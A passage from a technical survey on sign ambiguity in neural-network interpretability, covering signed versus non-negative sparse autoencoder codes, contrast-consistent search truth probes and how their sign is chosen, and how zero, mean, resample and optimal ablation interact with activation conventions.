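z = s(Wx + c) and x̂ = Dz + b.

The encoder has one row of W and one bias in c for each feature. The function s sets most of the resulting values to zero, which gives the code z. The decoder multiplies each entry zⱼ by that feature's direction dⱼ, a column of D, then adds the results and a bias b to get the reconstruction x̂. Training brings x̂ as close as possible to x. The features form a dictionary, which usually has many more features than x has entries.

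Most sparse autoencoders use ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK for s. JumpReLU sets every value below a positive threshold to zero. TopK keeps the k largest values, except any that are negative, and sets the rest to zero. All three keep the code from going negative, so a feature can add its direction to the reconstruction but can't subtract it. This removes the sign symmetry, because reversing dⱼ would require a code entry of −zⱼ.

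The convention still does not determine which end of a concept's scale the feature marks. The decoder bias can absorb a change from zⱼ to K − zⱼ, just as the next layer's bias can for a hidden unit. A feature with an activation of 5 on a tenth of inputs and 0 on the rest could be replaced by one with the opposite direction that is active on the other 90%. Training for sparsity favours the first version because it is active on fewer inputs, so an active feature in a non-negative code tends to indicate the rarer case.

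### One feature for two opposite concepts

A non-negative code needs two features to represent both ends of a scale. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) argue in *AbsTopK* that this splits natural axes, such as male and female or positive and negative sentiment, into separate features. They show that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK each solve a version of the same problem, which is to find the non-negative code closest to the encoder's values, subject to a sparsity penalty. If negative entries are allowed and at most k entries can be non-zero, the solution keeps the k values furthest from zero, whatever their sign. They call this function AbsTopK.

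The table shows both functions with k = 2. In the last column, feature B's encoder row, encoder bias and decoder column all have their signs reversed.

| Feature | Encoder value | TopK | AbsTopK | AbsTopK after flipping B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | −4 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The flip doesn't affect which features AbsTopK keeps, because it doesn't change the size of any value. Feature B contributes −4 times its direction before the flip and 4 times the reversed direction afterwards, so the reconstruction is the same. A signed code therefore restores the sign symmetry for every feature. In Zhu and colleagues' example, one feature is positive for "man" and negative for "woman", but an equally good autoencoder has the opposite signs.

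Splitting an axis into "male" and "female" features requires only one extra dictionary entry. The two features are rarely active together, so they usually take up one of the k active places, as a single signed feature would.

Zhu and colleagues trained autoencoders on two layers each of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Each dictionary had 16 times as many features as the activation vector had entries. AbsTopK had a lower reconstruction error than TopK and JumpReLU at most sparsity levels. They also compared the three on seven probing and steering tasks, including six from SAEBench, a test suite for sparse autoencoders. These are the average scores over the eight layers, where higher is better:

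| Task | AbsTopK | TopK | JumpReLU | Layers where AbsTopK was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing hazardous biology knowledge | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 6 of 8 |
| Avoiding features that absorb others | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 6 of 8 |
| Removing a spurious correlation from a classifier | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 8 of 8 |
| Disturbing one concept without affecting others | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 8 of 8 |
| Separating the attributes of an entity | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 6 of 8 |
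| Recovering given concepts from a few features | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 6 of 8 |

AbsTopK was best in 40 of the 48 comparisons and tied in one. This is a clear advantage, but the paper overstates it by saying that AbsTopK wins across the whole suite. Most of the gaps are a few hundredths, and the results table doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs.

Zhu and colleagues also used the features to steer Qwen and Gemma toward safer answers to harmful requests. At layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, AbsTopK raised the safety score from 17.0 to 81.3, compared with 78.2 for TopK and 79.1 for JumpReLU. It also reduced general knowledge the least, from 77.3 to 75.9. A simpler method, difference-in-means, scored 80.6 for safety at this layer and slightly beat AbsTopK at the other three. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation vector of examples without a concept from the average of examples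 with it, so human labels determine the sign of its direction.

### A contrary result

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) tested AbsTopK while studying whether repeated training runs find the same features. They counted two autoencoders as equivalent if reordering the features and reversing some signs makes them match, since the sign of a signed feature is arbitrary. For each pair of runs, they matched the features and measured the overlap in active features on the same input by dividing the number active in both runs by the number active in either.

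| Data | Error, TopK | Error, AbsTopK | Overlap, TopK | Overlap, AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, independent directions | 0.447 | 0.318 | 0.113 | 0.487 |
| Synthetic, clustered directions | 0.357 | 0.303 | 0.149 | 0.393 |
| Pythia-160M, a language model | 0.166 | 0.177 | 0.398 | 0.631 |
| DINOv2, a vision model | 0.217 | 0.235 | 0.519 | 0.524 |

On synthetic data, AbsTopK reconstructed better than TopK and was more consistent. On activations from the two real models it was still more consistent, but its reconstruction error was 7% to 8% higher. TopK also did better on two of the tasks where AbsTopK had done better at every layer in Zhu and colleagues' study. TopK scored 0.381 against 0.330 at removing a spurious correlation, and 0.043 against 0.031 at disturbing one concept without affecting others.

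Nelson and colleagues point out that the correlation test may favour TopK because the test sets features to zero. Zero naturally means that a concept is absent in a non-negative code, but it lies between two opposite concepts in a signed code. This can't explain the conflict between the studies, though, since AbsTopK won the same test in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

Nelson and colleagues suggest that differences in training may explain the conflicting reconstruction results. They normalised the inputs and feature directions, started the encoder as an approximate inverse of the decoder, and added a loss term to keep features from becoming permanently inactive. They also trained on 512 million tokens, compared with about 123 million activation vectors in the earlier study. If these choices improved the TopK baseline, it would be harder to outperform.

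The differences in sparsity and dictionary size are less likely explanations. The sparsity levels overlap, since Nelson and colleagues used 40 active features for vectors of 768 entries, and Zhu and colleagues tested similar proportions on Pythia-70M. Nelson and colleagues' dictionary had only 5.3 features per vector entry, so a code that lets one feature replace two should have helped more in their study, not less.

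A signed code may also suit the concepts in a real model less well than it suits the synthetic data, where each direction is equally likely to have a positive or negative coefficient, as the code assumes. Many concepts in a real model, such as text being in Hebrew, have no obvious opposite. Even when a concept has one, the two directions may not be exactly opposite, and two separate features can then fit them better than one.

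Signed codes can still reconstruct real activations well. Nelson and colleagues combined AbsTopK with a penalty on overlapping directions and an encoder that refines its code in five steps. This reduced the error to 0.148 on Pythia-160M and 0.191 on DINOv2, below TopK in both cases. But they compared it with a TopK model that had an ordinary encoder, so the improvement can't be credited to the signs. The features were also less consistent between runs than TopK's.

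### A probe for truth without labels

If a researcher misreads the sign of a feature that runs from "man" to "woman", they can usually catch the mistake by reading the text that activates it. The mistake is harder to notice when the two ends are "true" and "false" and nobody knows the right answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) for this situation.

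CCS takes a set of yes-or-no questions and writes each one with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It runs both versions through a language model and records the activations. It then subtracts the average over all "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No", to stop the probe from simply detecting the last word. The probe is a weighted sum followed by a sigmoid,

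p(x) = sigmoid(θ·x + b),

where x is now the adjusted activation vector. The output should be the probability that the statement is true.

Let p⁺ and p⁻ be the outputs for the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question. Training minimises the average over all questions of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term, consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term, confidence, rewards making one of the probabilities small. After training, CCS predicts "yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5.

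Neither term mentions which answers are true. Negating θ and b replaces every p with 1 − p, by the sigmoid identity from the section on exact symmetries. The consistency term becomes

((1 − p⁺) − p⁻)² = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)²,

which is what it was before. The confidence term becomes min(1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)². If the probe is consistent, then 1 − p⁺ = p⁻ and 1 − p⁻ = p⁺, so this term is also unchanged. The loss is then the same, but every answer is reversed.

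| Probe | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Consistent, flipped | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | No |
| Inconsistent | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | Yes |
| Inconsistent, flipped | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |

For an inconsistent probe, the flip can change the loss, because the confidence term rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, describe this as an unmotivated downward bias. A probe that must give the same output for every input has its lowest loss at 0.4 rather than 0.5. The bias favours pairs that add up to less than 1, which has nothing to do with truth. They correct it by taking the minimum over p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, so that the flip doesn't change the loss for any probe.

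CCS therefore sorts statements into two groups but does not determine which group is true. Because every clear statement is either true or false, "strongly true" and "far from false" are equivalent here. Only the sign remains to be chosen, and the wrong choice turns a probe with 90% accuracy into one with 10% accuracy.

### How researchers chose the sign

Burns and colleagues scored both possible labellings on the test set and reported the better one. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly gave 67.2% after correcting for their bias toward particular answers, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

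The test labels were used only to choose the sign, once per evaluation, but this choice can have a large effect on the score. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023), probes with random weights averaged 63.9% accuracy under the same rule, compared with 71.1% for CCS. A random direction is as likely as its opposite, so random probes would average 50% if labels were not used to choose the sign.

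Reporting the better labelling can also hide a reversal. Burns and colleagues placed absurdly wrong answers before each question to mislead the models. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when it was questioned directly, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. They interpret this as evidence that CCS recovers knowledge even when a model's outputs are unreliable. But scoring by the better labelling would have given the same result if the prefix had reversed all the probe's answers.

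A few questions with known answers would usually be enough to set the sign. If a probe is right 71% of the time, a majority vote over five independent questions picks the correct sign about 85% of the time. If the probe is right 90% of the time, the vote is correct about 99% of the time. The vote only helps if the probe's direction has the same meaning for those questions as for the ones nobody can answer.

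Burns and colleagues also described a way to set the sign without labels. It uses two statements from different groups, such as "cats are mammals" and "cats are birds". One must be true and the other false, so "cats are mammals and cats are birds" is false, and the group where the probe places it is the false one. Joining the statements with "or" should give a true statement instead.

The method works because "and" treats true and false differently, so swapping the two values everywhere turns it into "or". Negation is unaffected by the swap because a statement and its negation still have opposite values. Burns and colleagues offered the method as a possibility in principle, provided that the model can handle such combined statements. They used the test labels in their evaluation for simplicity.

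### When the two groups are not true and false

The two groups might not correspond to truth. Farquhar and colleagues prove that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe classifies the questions by that property and has zero loss. It outputs 1 for the "Yes" version and 0 for the "No" version when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. The flip of a linear probe is always another linear probe, but linear probes may not be able to compute every such property.

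They demonstrated the problem with film reviews. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, then trained probes on the activations of Chinchilla-70B. Accuracy at telling positive from negative reviews fell to chance. Many CCS probes perfectly separated the prompts by their final word, and whether a probe did so depended on its random starting weights. When the prompt included a fictional expert's opinion of the review, the probes learned to predict that opinion. Choosing the better sign can't repair such a probe, because neither sign makes its output match the right answers.

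Later versions of CCS changed the loss but kept the sign ambiguity. Fry and colleagues observe that CCS's answer depends only on whether θ·(x⁺ − x⁻) is positive, where x⁺ and x⁻ are the two activation vectors for a question. Their alternative loss uses the squares of the projections of x⁺ − x⁻ and x⁺ + x⁻, so reversing θ doesn't change it. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, look for a hyperplane in which x⁺ and x⁻ are mirror images. The reflection matrix is I − 2wwᵀ, where w is the hyperplane's unit normal, and it is the same for w and −w.

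Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, turned the search into an eigenvector calculation. This removed a weakness of CCS, whose accuracy on some datasets varied widely with the random starting weights. On questions from EntailmentBank, CCS averaged 79% with a standard deviation of 10 points over 30 runs. But the sign remains undetermined, as in principal component analysis, because the negative of an eigenvector is also an eigenvector.

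Evaluations still use labels to choose the sign. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports CCS's accuracy for the better of its two directions, which is 67% on mathematics problems and 63% on questions that invite common misconceptions. The paper's own method, which searches for a set of labels that are consistent and predictable from one another according to a language model, reached 77% and 90.9%.

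Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, choose the direction with the higher AUROC, which is the probability that a true statement scores above a false one. They also tested two methods that deal with signs during training. The first adds up many random probes, reversing any probe that disagrees with the running total on more than half of the examples. This stops the probes from cancelling each other out, but the total could still have either sign. The second adds an ordinary loss on labelled, easy statements about which of two numbers is larger. Those labels distinguish true from false, so they fix the probe's sign before it is tested on the harder questions.

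Neither method was reliable. When Canavan and colleagues asked whether political statements were factually correct, most methods followed the speaker's political leaning more closely than the facts. When a probe does this, choosing its sign only decides which side's statements it labels "true".

The sign matters even more when researchers use CCS to judge a model's values. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) applies CCS to pairs of safe and harmful statements. It calls a pattern "safe-aligned" if the probe gives the safe statement a high probability and the harmful one a low probability, and "harm-aligned" if the probe does the opposite, so flipping the probe's sign swaps the two labels.

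Their two new measures can't detect the swap. One of them, the contradiction index, is the probability that the model accepts both statements or rejects both, treating the two judgments as independent. With probabilities of 0.92 for the safe statement and 0.14 for the harmful one, it is

0.92 × 0.14 + 0.08 × 0.86 ≈ 0.198.

After a flip, the probabilities are 0.08 and 0.86, and the index is the same. The other measure, polar consistency, multiplies squared differences by the signs of two further differences. A flip reverses both signs and leaves the squares unchanged, so the result is the same. Both measures can show that a model separates safe statements from harmful ones, but which of the two it appears to treat as true depends entirely on how the researcher set the probe's sign.

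## What evidence can settle the sign

A few labelled statements can fix the sign of a probe like CCS. Hidden units have no labels, but training labels fix the sign of the network's outputs, and a researcher can trace a unit's effect to one of those outputs. The evidence has to come from quantities that stay the same when the unit changes sign. Any other quantity partly reflects the random starting weights or the researcher's choice of convention.

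### Quantities that survive a flip

Flipping a tanh unit negates its incoming weights w, bias b, activation h and outgoing weight v. None of these can settle the sign alone, but a product of two of them can, because the two minus signs cancel. The table shows this for the unit 1.5·tanh(2x − 1).

| Quantity | Original unit | Flipped unit |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weight w | 2 | −2 |
| Outgoing weight v | 1.5 | −1.5 |
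| Activation h at x = 1 | 0.76 | −0.76 |
| Contribution v·h at x = 1 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Product v·w | 3 | 3 |

The product v·w is positive, so the unit raises the output as x grows, whether training made both weights positive or both negative. With several inputs and outputs, each input-output pair has its own product. In a gated unit, the linear weights u take the place of w, so Gerstner and Schütze could rely on the sign of cos(u, v).

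Flipping an absolute-value unit negates w and b but leaves h and v unchanged, so the sign of the product v·w loses its meaning. The sign of v is still meaningful. For example, if |x − 2| has a negative outgoing weight, the score falls as x moves away from 2.

Replacing h with K − h changes the contribution by a constant, which the next layer's bias absorbs. The difference between two inputs removes that constant:

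v·(h(x₁) − h(x₂)).

In the running example, h = |x − 2| and the score is s = 3 − h, so the outgoing weight v is −1. Moving from x = 5 to x = 2 changes the unit's contribution to the score by −1·(0 − 3) = 3. If we replace h with K − h and set the outgoing weight to 1, the change is still K − (K − 3) = 3. The same calculation applies to a flipped sigmoid unit, where K = 1.

### From the output back to the unit

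The loss fixes the sign at the output because it decreases as the correct class's logit increases. No later layer can undo a reversed logit, because softmax has no weights to adjust.

The loss depends only on differences between logits. A unit with outgoing weights of 3 to "dog" and 5 to "car" raises the "dog" logit but makes "dog" less probable relative to "car", because the weight for that comparison is 3 − 5 = −2.

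For a unit in the last hidden layer, this difference in weights gives the direction of its effect. For an earlier unit, the researcher has to multiply the weights and the slopes of the activation functions along each path to the output, then add up the products. Flipping a tanh unit in the middle of a path reverses two signs in that path's product, so the total stays the same.

However, the slopes can change with the input. Suppose h feeds two units, a = ReLU(h) and b = ReLU(h − 3), and the logit is 2a − 4b. When h is between 0 and 3, only a is active and the logit rises by 2 for each unit of h. Above 3, it falls by 2, so a gradient calculated at h = 1 gives the wrong sign for h = 5. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out more generally that gradients are local and can misrepresent a component's importance in a highly nonlinear model. Most studies instead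 replace the activation with another value and run the rest of the network.

### Ablation under the two readings

Zero ablation sets the activation to 0 in order to remove the feature. In the running example, this instead gives every input the top score of 3, as if the feature were present everywhere.

The intensity version of the example has the hidden unit k = ReLU(3 − |x − 2|) and the score s = k. Setting k to 0 gives every input a score of 0.

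| Input x | Original score | Score with h = 0 | Score with k = 0 | Score with h or k at its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.33 |

On these inputs, the two networks compute the same function, and k is 3 − h. Yet a researcher who ablated h would see scores rise and might conclude that h suppresses the class, while ablating k would lower the scores and lead the same researcher to conclude that k supports it.

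The last column shows mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average over a set of inputs. To see why it gives the same result for both units, write the score in terms of K − h, as s = (K − h) + (3 − K), and let h̄ be the average of h. The average of K − h is K − h̄, so the ablated score is

(K − h̄) + (3 − K) = 3 − h̄,

which doesn't depend on K. Resample ablation uses the activation from another input x′ instead. The score becomes 3 − h(x′) in both versions, again without K. Zero ablation gives 3 − K, which can be any number.

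Zero ablation has the same effect on a tanh or gated unit before and after a pure negation, because −0 = 0. It is misleading when zero marks a match or some other informative state, as it can for ReLU, absolute-value and sigmoid units.

Mean ablation is safe only for straight-line conversions. If the unit computed exp(−h²) and later layers recovered the same score from it, its mean activation over the three inputs would be 0.34. This corresponds to h = 1.04 instead of 1.67, so the ablated score would be 1.96. Resampling would give the same scores as before because it uses only activations from actual inputs.

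Resampling also tests the sign directly. A researcher can take one input that has the feature, x = 2, and one that lacks it, x = 5, and replace the first input's activation with the second's. The score falls by 3 for both h and k, so both units carry evidence for the class. The researcher then checks which input had the larger activation. For k it was the input with the feature, so a high activation marks the match, as the intensity reading requires. For h it was the input without the feature, so a low activation marks the match.

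### How much the choice of ablation matters

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. Its main experiments still use zero ablation, but it repeats them with mean ablation as a check.

The two methods disagree more when the average activation is further from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares them on the 1% of units that matter most for each of many grammatical constructions. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, where the average activations are within about 0.0001 of zero, the accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, where the averages are often clearly different from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

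*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports that mean ablation gave more variable results across models, so it uses zero ablation. That is a practical reason, but it doesn't show that zero is neutral. In the running example, setting h to 0 gives the same wrong answer every time, so results can be consistent even when zero is not a neutral value.

Li and Janson say that ablation can do damage by deleting information about the input and by inserting false information, which they call spoofing. Setting h to 0 at x = 5 does both, because the later layers receive the activation of a perfect match. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage on average. This constant deletes as much information as any other, so they attribute any further damage from another method to spoofing.

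They tested this on GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median attention head or layer, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. Most of the damage from these three standard methods therefore came from spoofing, in which the replacement value misleads the rest of the network. Mean and resample ablation don't depend on where zero lies, but they can still cause spoofing. Optimal ablation measures how much a component matters, but the size of the damage doesn't show which end of the component's scale marks the feature.

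Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all replacement values on one scale. They pair an input x with an input x′ of the opposite class. With m as the average of the unit's two activations and Δ = h(x′) − h(x), replacing the activation with a value a amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(m − a)/Δ.

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, −1 replaces it with the activation from the other input, and 0 sets it halfway between the two. If we replace h with K − h and a with K − a, both m − a and Δ change sign, so the dose stays the same.

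Zero ablation sets a to 0 whatever the convention, so its dose changes with the convention. For x = 5 paired with x = 2, setting h to 0 is a dose of −1, which is a complete swap, while setting k to 0 is a dose of 1, which does nothing. Mean ablation has an average dose close to 0 if the two classes are balanced, but its dose for an individual pair can be far from 0, especially if the pair's activations are similar.

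### Describing units by their effects

Naming a unit after its strongest inputs ignores what the unit does downstream and, as Oikarinen and Weng found, misses most of its effect. It misses less in later layers. In ResNet-50, the top tenth of images by activation accounts for 12% of a unit's effect in the first layer and 39% in the last group of layers.

These figures may even understate the importance of low activations, because Oikarinen and Weng used zero ablation, which has no effect on an activation that is already zero. In the cherry network, where the logit is 3 − 2h, every cherry has h = 0, so zero ablation leaves its probability at 0.95 and raises the probabilities for plums and oranges to 0.95. By this measure, the unit matters for every fruit except cherries. Mean ablation would replace h with its mean of 3 and lower the cherry's probability from 0.95 to 0.05.

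Some researchers therefore describe units by what they do to the output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of doing this in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. One multiplies a feature's output direction by the model's final weight matrix to find the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses most. The other sets the feature to a high value and records which logits change.

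They then used two tests to compare these descriptions with ones based on top activations. In the input test, a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five. In the output test, the researchers generate text while amplifying the feature, then do the same for each of two random features. A language model has to pick which of the three sets of text fits the description.

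For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 85.6% of the descriptions from top activations passed the input test, compared with 71.2% of those from output weights. For dictionary features in Gemma-2-2B, descriptions from output weights did better on the output test, with 56.5% passing compared with 49.2% of those from top activations. Guessing would score 33% on that test. Descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence usually did best on both tests.

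The inputs that activate a feature and the outputs it promotes often complement each other as evidence. One feature is active on sentences about business competition and promotes the concept of war, which together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Another feature, in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description.

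Neither test settles the sign, though. The input test would reject a correct description of a distance unit, as would the evaluation prompt in the first section. The output test amplifies features but never reduces them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also say that, for simplicity, they did not distinguish between promoted and suppressed concepts. A description can therefore name a concept without specifying whether the feature makes it more or less likely.

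### Effects that change with context

A description by effect is most useful if the effect stays the same across inputs. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested whether it does for dictionary features from one layer of Gemma-2-2B. They removed each feature in up to 64 contexts where it was active and recorded how every logit changed. If a token's logit rises after the removal, the feature was suppressing that token.

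Most of the features came from a test of factual knowledge, in which the model has to name the country a city is in. Adding up the results for three types of sparse autoencoder gives 10,632 features with enough data to classify:

| Effects across contexts | Number of features | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 25 | 0.2 |
| One axis, with effects in both directions | 14 | 0.1 |
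| Several distinct directions | 12 | 0.1 |
| Other low-dimensional patterns | 2,032 | 19.1 |
| Diffuse | 2,589 | 24.4 |
| No pattern met the criteria | 5,960 | 56.1 |

Very few features push the logits in the same direction every time. Clean reversals, where the effect keeps its axis but changes sign, are just as rare. In a second group of 239 features, which the model used to copy words or follow rules given in the prompt, three had a consistent direction and none reversed cleanly. Hoang and colleagues suggest that such a feature performs the same operation on different words, so it affects different tokens each time.

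These results don't rule out a settled sign, because a feature's sign can be well defined for a particular output even when the feature has no consistent direction overall. Hoang and colleagues compared effects across the whole vocabulary, and a feature can affect one logit consistently while its other effects vary. Suppose removing a feature changes three logits by (−1, 5, 0) in one context and (−1, 0, 5) in another. The cosine between the two effects is only 0.04, but removing the feature lowers the first token's logit by 1 in both contexts.

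The sign of an activation's effect has to be measured on a particular output, because the same activation can support one answer and count against another. In a language model, one activation affects tens of thousands of logits and many units in later layers. Even a fixed effect on one token doesn't establish which input produced the activation. A positive activation of the "again" neuron always raises the logit of "again", but opposite inputs can produce it.

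### Direct and total effects

A unit's direct effect on a logit can also differ in sign from its total effect, which includes the responses of later units. Suppose h is never negative, a later unit computes c = 3h, and the logit is 2h − c. Raising h by 1 directly raises the logit by 2, but it also raises c by 3, so the total effect is to lower the logit by 1. To find out whether the unit makes an answer more likely, we need the total effect, which we can measure by ablating the unit and running all the later layers. The output weights give only the direct effect, which is what the unit itself adds to the logit.

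Ahmad and colleagues found many later units that counteract an earlier one. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and measured the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on this gap. They then changed the activations of these main neurons in steps and measured the contributions of 81 later directions, such as single neurons, whose output weights related to truth or falsity. For 68 of them, the contribution changed reliably as the activations changed, and for 52 of those 68, it moved opposite to the main neurons' signal.

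Such a unit can reverse its effect without any change to its weights. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B reduced the gap by 2.1 in the unaltered model, but increased it by 3.9 after a large enough change to the main neurons. The largest changes went far beyond the activations that ordinary inputs produce, so it is unclear how often such reversals happen in normal use. All the measurements come from a single task.

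Judging by output weights alone would have given the wrong role for some of these units. One neuron in Llama-3-8B had a slight effect against the correct answer in the unaltered model, even though it looks relevant to the verdict because its output weights affect "lie", "lies" and "lying".

### Detector or negated distance?

Even if all this evidence shows that a larger activation makes one class more probable in every context tested, the unit could be a graded detector, whose activation keeps growing as the feature gets stronger, or a negated distance, which peaks at a prototype. For example, x + 1 and 3 − |x − 2| are equal for every x up to 2, so any ablation or swap that uses only those inputs will give the same results for both. To distinguish them, the researcher has to test inputs beyond the supposed prototype, such as x = 5, where the detector gives 6 and the negated distance gives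 0.

If the activation does peak and then fall, we can still describe it either as closeness to 2 or as 3 minus the distance from 2, since both describe the same function. Oursland does the same at the output when he treats logits as negative distances.

Negating the logits doesn't always produce distances, because a distance can't be negative. Logits of 3 and −2 become −3 and 2. Adding 3 to both gives 0 and 5 without changing the softmax probabilities, but a logit of 4 on another input would need a larger constant. An activation can be written as K − d, with K fixed and d never negative, only if it has an upper limit. The detector's activation, x + 1, has no upper limit if x can be any number. But if x is a pixel value between 0 and 1, then x + 1 = 2 − (1 − x), so the activation is also 2 minus the distance from a fully bright pixel.
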